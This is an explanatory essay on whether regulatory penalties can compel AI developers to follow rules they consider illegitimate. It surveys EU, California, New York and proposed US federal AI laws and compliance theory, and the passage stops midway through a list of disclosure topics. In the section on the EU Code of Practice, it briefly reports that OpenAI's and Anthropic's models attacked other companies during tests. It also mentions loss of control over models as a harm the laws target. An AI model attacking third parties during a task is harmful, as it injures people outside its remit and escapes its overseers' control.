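# Whether regulatory penalties can compel an AI developer to obey rules it regards as illegitimate

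## The rules, the penalties and the question

A regulatory penalty is a punishment, most often a fine, that a public authority can impose on a company for breaking a rule. Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have only recently come under rules written for them. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, California enacted a law on the most powerful models in September 2025, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Congress is considering several bills. Not every developer accepts all of these rules. A company may object to the expense, but it may also believe that a rule is unlawful or unjust, or that the regulator had no authority to make it. Scholars of regulation have long asked whether the threat of punishment can make such a company obey anyway. Most of the evidence comes from older industries, because regulators have held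 their powers over AI models for less than a year.

### Compute thresholds

A developer trains a model by running software that repeatedly adjusts the model's numerical parameters to improve its output. Engineers measure this computation in floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as multiplications. A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which legal duties apply.

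The EU threshold of 10^25 operations applies to general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for models that can perform many different tasks, such as large language models. Under *Article 51* of the Act, published by the European Commission, a general-purpose model whose training exceeded this threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so belongs to the class of models "with systemic risk". Providers of these models have additional duties to address large-scale harm, which includes chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

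California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. A company above it is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, it is a "large frontier developer" and carries most of the duties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis written for legislators shortly before the bill passed, explains these definitions.

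Lawmakers use computation as a stand-in for a model's capability, which is what worries them. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. Computation is a practical measure because a developer has to plan and pay for hardware, so it knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before the run starts. Tests of capability come later and are open to dispute. SB 53 relies on this advance knowledge by treating a company as a frontier developer once it has begun training a model on which it intends to use the law's threshold amount of computation, before there is a finished model to test.

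A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount of computation. It can then miss dangerous models and catch models that have become ordinary. Recital 111 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for adjusting the threshold over time and supplementing it with capability benchmarks, and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary. California's legislature kept that power for itself. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust who counts as a covered developer, but in the final version a state department only recommends changes each year.

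The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Warner wrote, does not use a compute threshold. It covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, and a new federal board would determine which capabilities qualify. This definition tracks the danger more closely than a compute threshold does, but it gives a developer more to dispute, so the bill provides a procedure for contesting the need to register a model. Under a compute threshold, a company has little room to dispute whether it has crossed the line, though it can still dispute whether the threshold is a meaningful measure of danger.

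### Reporting duties

A reporting duty is a legal duty to tell a regulator or the public about a model, its risks or an incident. SB 53 consists largely of such duties. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model, including the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. About every three months, a large frontier developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally.

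California gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury or death, and 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the 15 days to 72 hours but otherwise follows California closely, with the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds. It also closes a possible gap by counting the computation a developer spends on further training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

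These duties are lighter than they may seem. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes, SB 53 sets no particular safety standard but requires a developer to explain whether and how it manages the risks. The developer may redact trade secrets, and its incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Another California law, AB 2013, imposes a different kind of duty because it requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, whose composition companies guard from competitors.

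In the EU, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The Commission can then send a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers, which under the European Commission's *Article 91* must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies. It may also require access to the model itself, which a developer would probably find the most intrusive demand in these laws. Under the procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can ask to inspect source code and model weights (the trained parameters), among other things, and can make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the inspectors did.

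### Who can punish what

The EU has the heaviest penalties in force. *Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the ceiling once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently infringed the rules, failed to answer a request for information properly, refused access to a model, or failed to carry out a measure that the Commission requested.

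Under Article 93, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The penalty for refusing is again a fine, under Article 101. The procedural rules of July 2026 go further. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence on its face shows an infringement, the Commission can order interim measures that keep a model off the market before it has opened proceedings.

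An ordinary case moves more slowly. The Commission sends its preliminary findings, the provider has at least 21 days to answer in writing, and the Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase any fine. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. If the conduct is continuing, the five years start only when it stops, so a provider cannot avoid a fine by disobeying until the time limit passes. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date, but the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these providers, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The first use of the powers seems to have been a round of information requests to more than 30 companies, which *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates to 1 September.

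California's penalties are much smaller. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large frontier developer owes up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty. Some summaries of SB 53 give an outdated cap of $10 million, which legislators cut to $1 million while the bill was pending, according to the committee analysis. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Frontier developers below that threshold still have to report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention these developers.

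New York's legislature made the same cut. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended act also contains a small periodic penalty, a fine that grows with each day or week of disobedience. A large frontier developer that operates in New York without filing a statement of its ownership and contact details can owe $1,000 a day.

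Bills in Congress rely far more heavily on periodic penalties. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders to suspend a model, and the bill-tracking service PolicyRisk's *HR9925* puts the civil penalty for defying one at up to $10 million per violation per day. Warner's bill sets a minimum fine of $100,000 a day, with no maximum, for releasing a covered model without giving the National Security Agency access to it at least 21 days beforehand. The Attorney General must first allow the provider seven days to withdraw the model and grant the access. Oddly, the daily fine runs for as long as the model is available without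 the provider having obtained the agency's "voluntary security guidance", and a company that rejects the rule could use that wording to contest it.

| Law or bill | Who can punish | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission, through its AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; can also seek restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
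| California SB 53 | State Attorney General, by civil action | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | No enforcer named in the act | No amount in the act | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | State Attorney General; for missing disclosure statements, an office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day for a missing statement | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
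| FRONTIER Act | US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in | Up to $1 million per violation per day | House bill |
| Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act | US Attorney General | At least $100,000 a day | Senate bill |

Unlike the other laws in this section, AB 2013 has no penalty clause, so a state enforcer would probably have to use California's general law against unfair competition.

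Two more Senate bills have daily fines. S. 2938, from 2025, would charge at least $1 million a day for deploying a model above 10^26 operations without taking part in a federal testing programme, according to the summary service Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Another, by Warner and Senator Brian Schatz, would allow up to $250,000 per violation per day, as Mills reports. None of these bills is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a committee hearing in September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, and any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 lapses. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, find it still unclear what shape their AI legislation will take. The FRONTIER Act would replace the frontier safety laws of California,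 New York and Illinois with a federal regime, so its larger penalties could replace the smaller ones in the table.

How a penalty accumulates matters more than the headline figure. Over a year of continuous disobedience, a single violation could cost $365 million under the FRONTIER Act and would cost at least $36.5 million under Warner's bill. SB 53 has no daily rate, so the same year would cost at most $1 million unless a court counted each day as a new violation. The EU fine does not grow by the day either. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments in explaining how to set the fine but gives no rate for them, and the duration of an infringement affects the fine only within the 3% ceiling.

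### The question

The question is whether, and under what conditions, a sanction changes what a developer does when it is able to obey a rule but rejects it. This excludes companies that break a rule for other reasons, such as not realising that it applies to them, lacking the staff to comply, or thinking the rule proper but gambling on not getting caught.

Perceived legitimacy is a company's belief that a rule, or the authority behind it, is entitled to be obeyed whatever the penalty. A company rejects a rule, in this sense, when it lacks that belief. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed SB 53 and Anthropic supported it, but a company can lobby against a bill and still consider itself bound once the bill becomes law. Courts and legislatures decide whether the company is right about a rule's legitimacy, and the question of whether penalties can compel it to obey is the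 same either way.

Whether a penalty changed a developer's behavior depends on what the developer would have done without the threat. New York's RAISE Act includes a legislative finding that the major developers had already adopted frontier AI frameworks voluntarily. If one of those companies publishes a framework under SB 53, its compliance is therefore weak evidence that a $1 million penalty compels anything. It would be much stronger evidence if a company refused to publish one, lost in court and then published. Developers also have more options than obeying or disobeying. A developer can publish a framework too vague to bind it, sue to have the rule struck down, keep its model out of the jurisdiction, or pay the fine and carry on.

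Suppose a company has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. It believes that the number of operations is no guide to a model's danger and that the Commission has no business looking at its weights. The Commission adopts a decision under the AI Act that requires access to those weights, with the company's logging switched off. Granting access would take the engineers perhaps a few days. The compliance cost is everything the company gives up by obeying, which here is mostly the secrecy of its most valuable asset. The expected penalty is a fine of up to 3% of turnover, multiplied by the chance that the Commission imposes it. A company that cared only about money would compare the two. This one also thinks the demand is wrong, which might lead it to refuse even when obeying would be cheaper, or might make no difference.

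## What it means for a company to regard a rule as illegitimate

Suppose a rule requires a developer to hand over its model weights. If the developer calls the rule "overreach", it may mean that the rule breaks a higher law, that the wrong body made it, or only that the rule requires too much. These complaints are easy to confuse, but each needs a different remedy.

### Five objections and a complaint about cost

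The company in the example could object to the Commission's demand on any of these grounds:

- The rule is legally invalid. It conflicts with a higher law, such as a constitution, a treaty or a protection for trade secrets. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, objects in this way in its lawsuit against California's AB 2013.
- The body lacks authority. Perhaps someone may inspect the weights, but not the Commission, or not when the company is based in California. Foreign regulators often meet this objection. *Regulatory Territory and General Deterrence Across Borders*, a study of Swiss banks facing American law enforcement, examines whether the banks saw themselves as inside American territory for this purpose.
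- The procedure was unfair. The Commission gave no reasons, or it heard the company's competitors and not the company.
- The rule is unjust. Its content is wrong even if the proper body adopted it in the proper way, for example because it exposes one company's secrets and spares a rival with an equally capable model.
- The rule is pointless or unworkable. Inspecting weights tells the inspectors little about what a model will do, or nobody can do it securely.

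Any of these objections can hold without the others. A parliament with undoubted authority can pass an unjust law after a fair debate, and an agency can make a sensible rule that lies outside its powers. Invalidity and lack of authority overlap, since courts usually strike down a rule that its maker had no power to make. But a company that thinks one rule violates its rights can accept everything else the regulator does, while a company that denies the regulator's authority has a reason to reject all of it. Raising the penalty resolves none of the five objections. Courts can settle disputes over validity and authority, and a new hearing can repair an unfair procedure. An unjust or pointless rule is harder to get rid of, because a court will often uphold a law it thinks foolish, and the company then has to persuade the legislature.

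A company that complains only about a rule's cost is defending its own interests without disputing that it ought to obey. One test is whether the company would still object if the government reimbursed the whole cost of compliance, including the delay and the value of any secrets lost. A company that minded only the expense would stop complaining, but one that thinks the Commission has no right to inspect its model weights would still object. The test fails for some legal objections, such as the claim that the state is taking the company's property without compensation, because payment would resolve them even though they challenge the rule's legitimacy.

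A company can also make cost a question of justice by arguing that a burden is out of proportion to the benefit. CCIA Europe, a lobby that represents Meta, Google, Amazon and other large technology companies, objected to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models partly on these grounds. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, quotes its complaints that the Code imposes a "disproportionate burden" and that some copyright measures fall "outside the [AI] Act's remit". Making the measures cheaper would weaken the first complaint but not the second.

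### Legitimacy as a felt obligation

A company can hold any of the five objections and still consider itself bound by a rule, much as a driver waits at a red light on an empty road. The psychologist Tom Tyler has studied this attitude. His *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation* (2006) defines legitimacy as a property of an authority or institution that leads people to believe it is appropriate, proper and just. People who believe this feel that they ought to defer to its decisions, and they do so voluntarily rather than out of fear of punishment.

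Tyler's later essay *Understanding the Force of Law* (2016) lists this sense of obligation alongside social norms and moral values as reasons for obeying that do not depend on sanctions. Separating these reasons helps with the five objections. A developer that finds a reporting duty unjust has lost its moral reason to comply. It may still feel obliged because an elected legislature passed the law, and it may still worry about what customers and employees would think if it ignored the law. Compliance depends entirely on the penalty only when these other reasons are gone too.

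Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, divide legitimacy into two parts, the obligation to obey and trust in the authority. A developer could have one without the other. For example, it might accept that EU law binds it but doubt that the AI Office can keep model weights from being stolen and posted online. It would then probably publish the summary of its training data on time but fight a demand for access to its models.

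Obedience alone is poor evidence of whether a company regards a rule as legitimate. In *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, Levi, Sacks and Tyler distinguish the sense of obligation, which they call value-based legitimacy, from the compliance that may follow from it. An outsider sees only the compliance, and a company can comply for years without feeling any obligation.

The sociologist Mark Suchman studied legitimacy from the perspective of organisations that want to be accepted. His 1995 article *Managing Legitimacy* distinguished three kinds, and *Moral multiplexity*, by Reinecke, Bommel and colleagues, summarises them. Pragmatic legitimacy depends on what an audience calculates it gains from the organisation. Cognitive legitimacy rests on assumptions so familiar that nobody examines them. Moral legitimacy depends on whether people judge that the organisation does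 the right thing in the right way.

Suchman's scheme also works if the regulator is the organisation and the developer its audience. A developer might support the AI Office on pragmatic grounds, because one European rulebook is easier to follow than 27 national ones. It might support it on moral grounds, because it thinks the public deserves protection from dangerous models and the AI Office goes about this fairly. A tax authority has cognitive legitimacy when a company files its accounts every year without anyone asking why the state may demand them. The AI Office is too new to have much cognitive legitimacy, which may be one reason developers argue about first principles with AI regulators but have long since stopped doing so with the tax office.

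Pragmatic support is the least useful of the three kinds to a regulator that wants companies to obey a costly rule. A company that supports a rule for its benefits will reconsider when those benefits change, so it does not see obeying the rule as a duty that holds whatever the penalty.

### Three images of the firm

In their 1984 chapter *The "Criminology of the Corporation" and Regulatory Enforcement Strategies*, the political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz asked why firms break rules. They described three images of the firm that regulators and scholars hold, and argued that each calls for a different style of enforcement.

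The first type of firm is the amoral calculator, which breaks a rule when doing so is profitable. It obeys once the expected penalty exceeds the cost of compliance, whether or not it thinks the rule is legitimate. A higher penalty may also make it try harder to avoid detection. The regulator should act as a police officer towards such a firm.

A political citizen is normally inclined to obey, partly from respect for law and partly because a good reputation is worth having, but it may disobey a rule that it finds arbitrary or unreasonable. This image gives a less definite prediction about penalties. If the firm accepts the rule, raising the penalty changes little because the firm already complies. If it rejects the rule, a higher penalty may secure compliance without resolving the disagreement. The firm would then probably express its disagreement in other ways, such as a lawsuit, lobbying,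 or a safety framework that meets the wording of the law but commits the company to nothing. It may also take the higher penalty as further evidence that the regulator is unreasonable, and resist more strongly. Kagan and Scholz thought that a regulator should deal with such firms as a politician would, by listening, explaining, and adapting the rule where it fits badly.

Rules often fit badly. In *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, Scholz (1997) explains that a rule that strikes a good balance across a whole country will be too strict in some places and too lax in others. Compute thresholds have the same defect. The owner of a mediocre model that falls above the threshold has a real grievance, even if the threshold is a sensible rule overall.

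An organisationally incompetent firm intends to comply but fails because its managers do not know the rule or have not arranged for anyone to follow it. Raising the penalty has little effect on a firm that does not realise it is breaking the rule. But even a small fine may help once an inspector has found the problem. Scholz suggests that such a fine works by drawing managers' attention to risks they had overlooked. Kagan and Scholz thought the regulator should act as a consultant to these firms.

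Of the three images, only the political citizen breaks a rule because it disagrees with it, so that image is closest to a developer that rejects a rule as illegitimate. But one developer can fit all three images. It could decide that a vague training-data summary under AB 2013 is worth the small risk of a lawsuit, refuse on principle to give the Commission access to its model weights, and miss California's 15-day deadline for incident reports because the engineers never told the lawyers. A regulator that treated all three failures alike would mishandle at least one of them.

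Critics of the more forgiving images of firms reply that firms offend deliberately far more often than these images allow, and that talk of persuasion shields them. Scholz himself still considered the simple model of deterrence, in which a well-informed firm weighs the penalty against the gain, a powerful tool. But he confined it to conditions in which penalties are the main motive and "laws are clear and legitimate". A clear compute threshold can fall outside those conditions if the developer regards it as illegitimate.

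### Whether a company can hold such a belief

Tyler's account is about people, and some philosophers deny that a company can believe anything. According to *Corporate Weakness of Will*, a philosophical paper on firms that fail to do what they judge best, opponents of corporate moral responsibility think a firm wants, intends or judges only in a purely metaphorical sense. The philosopher Peter French, who took the other side, held that a corporation acts through employees working within the roles its structure gives them.

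We can predict what a penalty will do without settling this dispute. For that purpose, a company regards a rule as illegitimate when the people who decide its response treat the company as having no obligation to obey the rule, and the company's decisions follow from that. Board minutes, instructions to staff and court filings can all be evidence of this position. It does not require unanimity, which is rare in a large company.

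Suppose the chief executive thinks the Commission's demand for the weights is an abuse of power, while the general counsel thinks it is lawful. The security engineers have no view about the law but fear a leak, and some of the safety researchers are quietly pleased that somebody outside will look at the model. Whose opinion counts depends on the duty. Refusing access to the weights takes a decision at the top, so the chief executive's view probably prevails. An incident report depends on the engineer who notices the incident and the lawyer who decides whether it meets the legal definition, and they may well file it whatever the chief executive thinks of the statute. The company could then regard both rules as illegitimate but break only the one requiring access to the weights.

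A large fine can lead a company to comply even if its chief executive still believes the Commission's demand is an outrage, because the fine gives the general counsel a stronger argument for complying. *Images of Organizations*, an article about regulating conflicts of interest, treats an organisation's behaviour as the product of both external forces and internal structure. The same fine could therefore have different effects on two developers of equal size with equal objections if their internal structures differ.

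A single person can also be divided about a rule. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) describe business executives as torn between making money, obeying the law and acting responsibly, so the regulator's approach can bring out one motive or another. If they are right, a company's view of a rule may depend partly on how the regulator behaves, and the opposition a penalty has to overcome is not fixed. That view can also change overnight when the board appoints a new chief executive.

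### Sincere and strategic objections

An objection is sincere if the company would hold it even if it gained nothing by doing so. It is strategic if the company voices it to get something, such as a delay, a weaker rule or a better negotiating position. Both kinds are worded the same way because the same lawyers draft them. The difference matters to a regulator because a strategic objector, like the amoral calculator, should yield once obeying serves its interests better than disobeying, while a sincere one might not.

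A company's objection to a rule can be both sincere and self-serving. *The Limits of Corporate Social Responsibility* applies to corporate decision-makers an idea that the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza developed to explain juvenile delinquency, that people break norms more easily when they can justify doing so. Sykes and Matza named five common techniques of justification: denying responsibility, denying the injury, denying the victim, condemning the condemners and appealing to higher loyalties. The last two closely resemble objections to a rule's legitimacy. An executive who says that the regulators are incompetent, or that the country needs its AI companies to move fast, may sincerely believe it and may also have come to believe it because it was convenient. An outsider who knew what such an executive believed still could not predict how the company would behave if the penalty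 changed.

What the company does at its own expense is better evidence. Suppose a developer refuses to file New York's statement of ownership and contact details, which would take an afternoon, and instead pays $1,000 a day and spends several million dollars on lawyers. The cost of compliance cannot explain this, so the company seems to be acting on principle, probably because it denies New York's authority. But it may instead fear that filing would concede the state's jurisdiction and expose it to more expensive duties later. To tell which, one would need to know what the company would do if New York could bind itself to impose no further duties. A company guarding against later costs would file, but one that denied the state's authority might still refuse, and strategy would then be a poor explanation.

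Now suppose that another developer delays a model by two months for government testing, loses $300 million in sales and makes no complaint. It may regard the testing rule as legitimate, but it may also have noticed that the delay hurts smaller rivals more, or it may fear the fine. What it does after the government stops enforcing the rule would be better evidence of its view than what it did before. If it keeps submitting its models, fear of the fine can no longer fully explain its behaviour, although it still has a commercial reason to submit them if customers have come to expect tested models.

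The more useful signs that a company regards a rule as illegitimate are that its objection names a defect specific enough for the regulator to fix, that it drops the objection after the fix, and that it raises the same objection to rules that work in its favour. Outsiders can't tell what the company thinks of a rule from the rule's cost or the company's compliance record. If a company denounces unelected regulators and then asks one to act against a competitor, outsiders have reason to doubt its objection.

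### Meta, xAI and the EU Code of Practice

These tests can be applied to the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to providers of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing is voluntary, and a provider that signs can show compliance with the Act by adhering to the Code. A company that declines to sign therefore breaks no rule, so companies' responses to the Code are evidence about their objections, not about disobedience.

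Meta declined to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice on 18 July 2025. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, as saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* gives his more specific reasons, which were that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The remark about scope is an objection to authority, while the one about uncertainty is a complaint that the rule is unworkable, and perhaps that it is costly. The remark about Europe's path is a judgement on policy that any opponent of the Act could share.

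The objection that a voluntary document exceeds its legal scope makes more sense in light of how the Commission treats companies that do not sign. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), these companies must show compliance by other adequate means and report their measures to the AI Office. The Commission expects them to explain how these measures satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they do. For signatories, the Commission promised to focus on whether they keep to the Code, and to treat those that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. The Code is thus something of a standard even for companies that rejected it, and declining to sign can bring extra work and scrutiny, though not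 a penalty.

xAI took a middle course. On 31 July 2025 it said that it would sign the safety and security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Its statement, which The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes, began by saying that "xAI supports AI safety". It went on to call other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach. The Commission's response was that xAI would have to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by alternative means.

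xAI's choice is informative because it accepted the chapter written for the most advanced models and declined the two that apply to every provider. A company that rejected the Commission's authority altogether would have had no reason to sign any of it. Its objection to the copyright chapter also fits its lawsuit against AB 2013, since both concern what a developer must do or disclose about its training data. Consistency of this kind is what a sincere objection would produce. Unfortunately a company that wanted to keep its training data secret for commercial reasons would behave in the same way, and the public record does not separate the two.

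Meta's record is longer and less consistent. In September 2024 it was not among the 115 signatories of the AI Pact, an earlier set of voluntary commitments, although a spokesperson said that it might join later (Agence Europe, *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories*). In June 2026 it was the last major American developer that had not agreed to submit its models for federal review in the United States (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*). In July 2026, however, Meta signed a different EU code under the same AI Act, on labelling AI-generated content. Reinisch (2026), in the company statement *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, linked the decision to labelling work that Meta had been doing since February 2024. By December Meta had also signed the Trump administration's AI accord, under which companies agreed to hire an external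 auditor to monitor model safety (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

This record counts against the idea that Meta rejects the Commission's authority in general. It signed one of the Commission's codes, and it held out against American reviewers as well as European ones. Meta may have objected sincerely to particular measures in the 2025 Code, or it may sign whatever requires little beyond what it already does. The labelling code fits the second explanation fairly well. The American accord fits it less well, unless Meta already had such an audit under way. Meta, Google and Amazon all belong to the lobby that called parts of the 2025 Code outside the Act's remit, but Google and Amazon signed it and Meta did not.

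In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta was not on the list, and xAI was still committed to only one chapter. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, about a week before the date Mills gives. Mätzler reads the requests as showing that the AI Office expects companies to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in some other way.

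Companies that signed have still received information requests from the Commission. In October, AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, as recipients, after their models had attacked other companies during tests. The Commission had earlier named none of the recipients, so it is not publicly known whether Meta or xAI has had to explain how it complies without the chapters it rejected.

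## What counts as compelled compliance

A threatened fine can change what a developer does without making it obey the rule, so whether penalties can compel an unwilling developer depends partly on which responses count as compliance.

### Six responses to a threat

Imagine a rule that requires developers to test every new model for its ability to help people make biological weapons, and to publish the result. One developer believes that the regulator had no power to make this rule, and the regulator threatens to fine it. The developer could respond in any of these ways:

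- Full obedience. It tests the model as hard as it can, publishes the result even if it is embarrassing, and points out the weaknesses of the test.
- Grudging obedience. It runs an adequate test, publishes the result and does nothing more.
- Creative compliance. It tests a version of the model that refuses most questions about biology, and truthfully publishes the low score.
- Concealment. It gets a bad result and publishes an older, better one.
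- Open refusal. It publishes nothing and tells the regulator why.
- Withdrawal. It releases the model only in countries without the rule.

These responses can usually be told apart by checking, in order, whether the company still does what the rule governs in the place where it applies, whether it follows the rule's wording, and whether the regulator or the public gets what the rule was for. A company that has stopped the activity there has withdrawn. One that continues but breaks the wording is refusing openly if it admits the breach and concealing it if it doesn't. One that follows the wording but defeats the purpose is complying creatively. One that satisfies both is obeying, and its obedience is grudging if it would stop as soon as the threat disappeared.

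That last question is the hardest to answer from outside. The question about purpose is open to dispute because legislatures often pass a rule for several reasons. One company can also respond differently to different parts of the same rule. A lawsuit is not on the list because it can accompany any of the six, and a developer can sue over a rule while complying with all its terms.

The term "creative compliance" comes from Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, who studied how British companies handled accounting rules. Their article *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991) describes companies that used the law itself to escape legal control. For example, a corporate group could keep debt out of its accounts without falsifying them by placing the borrowing in a company that fell just outside the legal definition of a subsidiary. This broke no rule, so a larger penalty would not have prevented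 it.

Regulators tend to respond to such schemes with more detailed rules, and each new detail gives lawyers another boundary to work around. Broad principles are harder to evade, but companies can challenge them as too vague to follow. California's law on training data has run into both problems.

### Attitude and conduct

The psychologist Valerie Braithwaite separated people's attitude to an authority from their conduct in her work on Australian taxpayers, *Dancing with Tax Authorities* (2003). She described five "motivational postures", or stances that signal how much distance people want to keep from an authority. The table adapts them to an AI developer, with examples of conduct that could go with each.

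| Posture | What the developer thinks | Conduct that could go with it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The rules are worthwhile and we ought to help them work | Full obedience, or a careless filing by a company sure of its own good intentions |
| Capitulation | The regulator is in charge and will leave us alone if we do as it says | Punctual filings that contain what the form requires |
| Resistance | The regulator is unfair, so we must watch it and push back | Complaints and lawsuits, often alongside obedience |
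| Disengagement | There is no point in dealing with the regulator | Unanswered letters, missed deadlines, withdrawal |
| Game-playing | The law is something to shape to our own ends | Creative compliance |

Braithwaite's later book, *Defiance in Taxation and Governance* (2009), treats resistance as a more hopeful kind of defiance than disengagement or game-playing. Resistant people object to how an authority uses its power but still care what it does. Disengaged people and game-players have stopped taking the authority seriously, so better treatment is less likely to win them back. A game-player may still have a spotless record, unlike a resister, who will have many disputes on file. People and companies can hold several postures at once.

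### Which responses count as success

When a rule requires only an act, grudging obedience fully achieves its purpose. New York can use a developer's ownership and contact details just as well if the developer resented filing them. An order to take a model off the market also succeeds if the developer obeys it unwillingly.

Compelled compliance is worth much less when a rule needs judgment or candour. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it assesses catastrophic risk, and the company knows far more about its models than any official does. The Attorney General can see whether a framework exists, and sometimes whether the company has followed it, but cannot so easily see that the staff left out the risk that worried them most. A threatened fine puts pressure on the parts that officials can check, and a company that resents the rule has little reason to volunteer the rest. Counting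 published frameworks would then make the law look more successful than it is.

Some duties require both an act and cooperation. Giving the Commission access to model weights is an act, but inspectors may also need the company's engineers to explain how to run the model, and engineers can be slow and unhelpful without refusing anything.

Whether withdrawal counts as a success depends on the rule's purpose. If a rule exists to keep untested models away from the public, a developer that withdraws achieves that purpose, at least when nobody can download the model from abroad. Withdrawal does not serve a disclosure rule, because the company discloses nothing. Open refusal means the penalty has failed, but a regulator should still prefer it to concealment. A regulator that knows about a refusal can go to court, whereas concealment leaves it believing that the rule works.

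Compliance is compelled when a penalty leads a company to carry out the purpose of a rule it rejects. Grudging obedience counts fully if the rule requires an act, but only partly if it requires candour. Creative compliance, which follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose, does not count, even though the regulator may be unable to punish it.

### California's training-data law

AB 2013 is a useful case because it requires disclosure, and because developers with different attitudes to the law had to cover the same topics. The governor signed it in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, free or paid, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence systems. The developer must post documentation on its website, including a "high-level summary" of its datasets. Public.Law's *Civil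 Code section 3111* gives the twelve topics that the summary has to cover:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, for which a general range is enough
4. the types of data points
5. whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
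7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of consumers
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
10. the period of collection, and whether collection continues
11. the dates when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether development involved synthetic data, which is data that a computer generates

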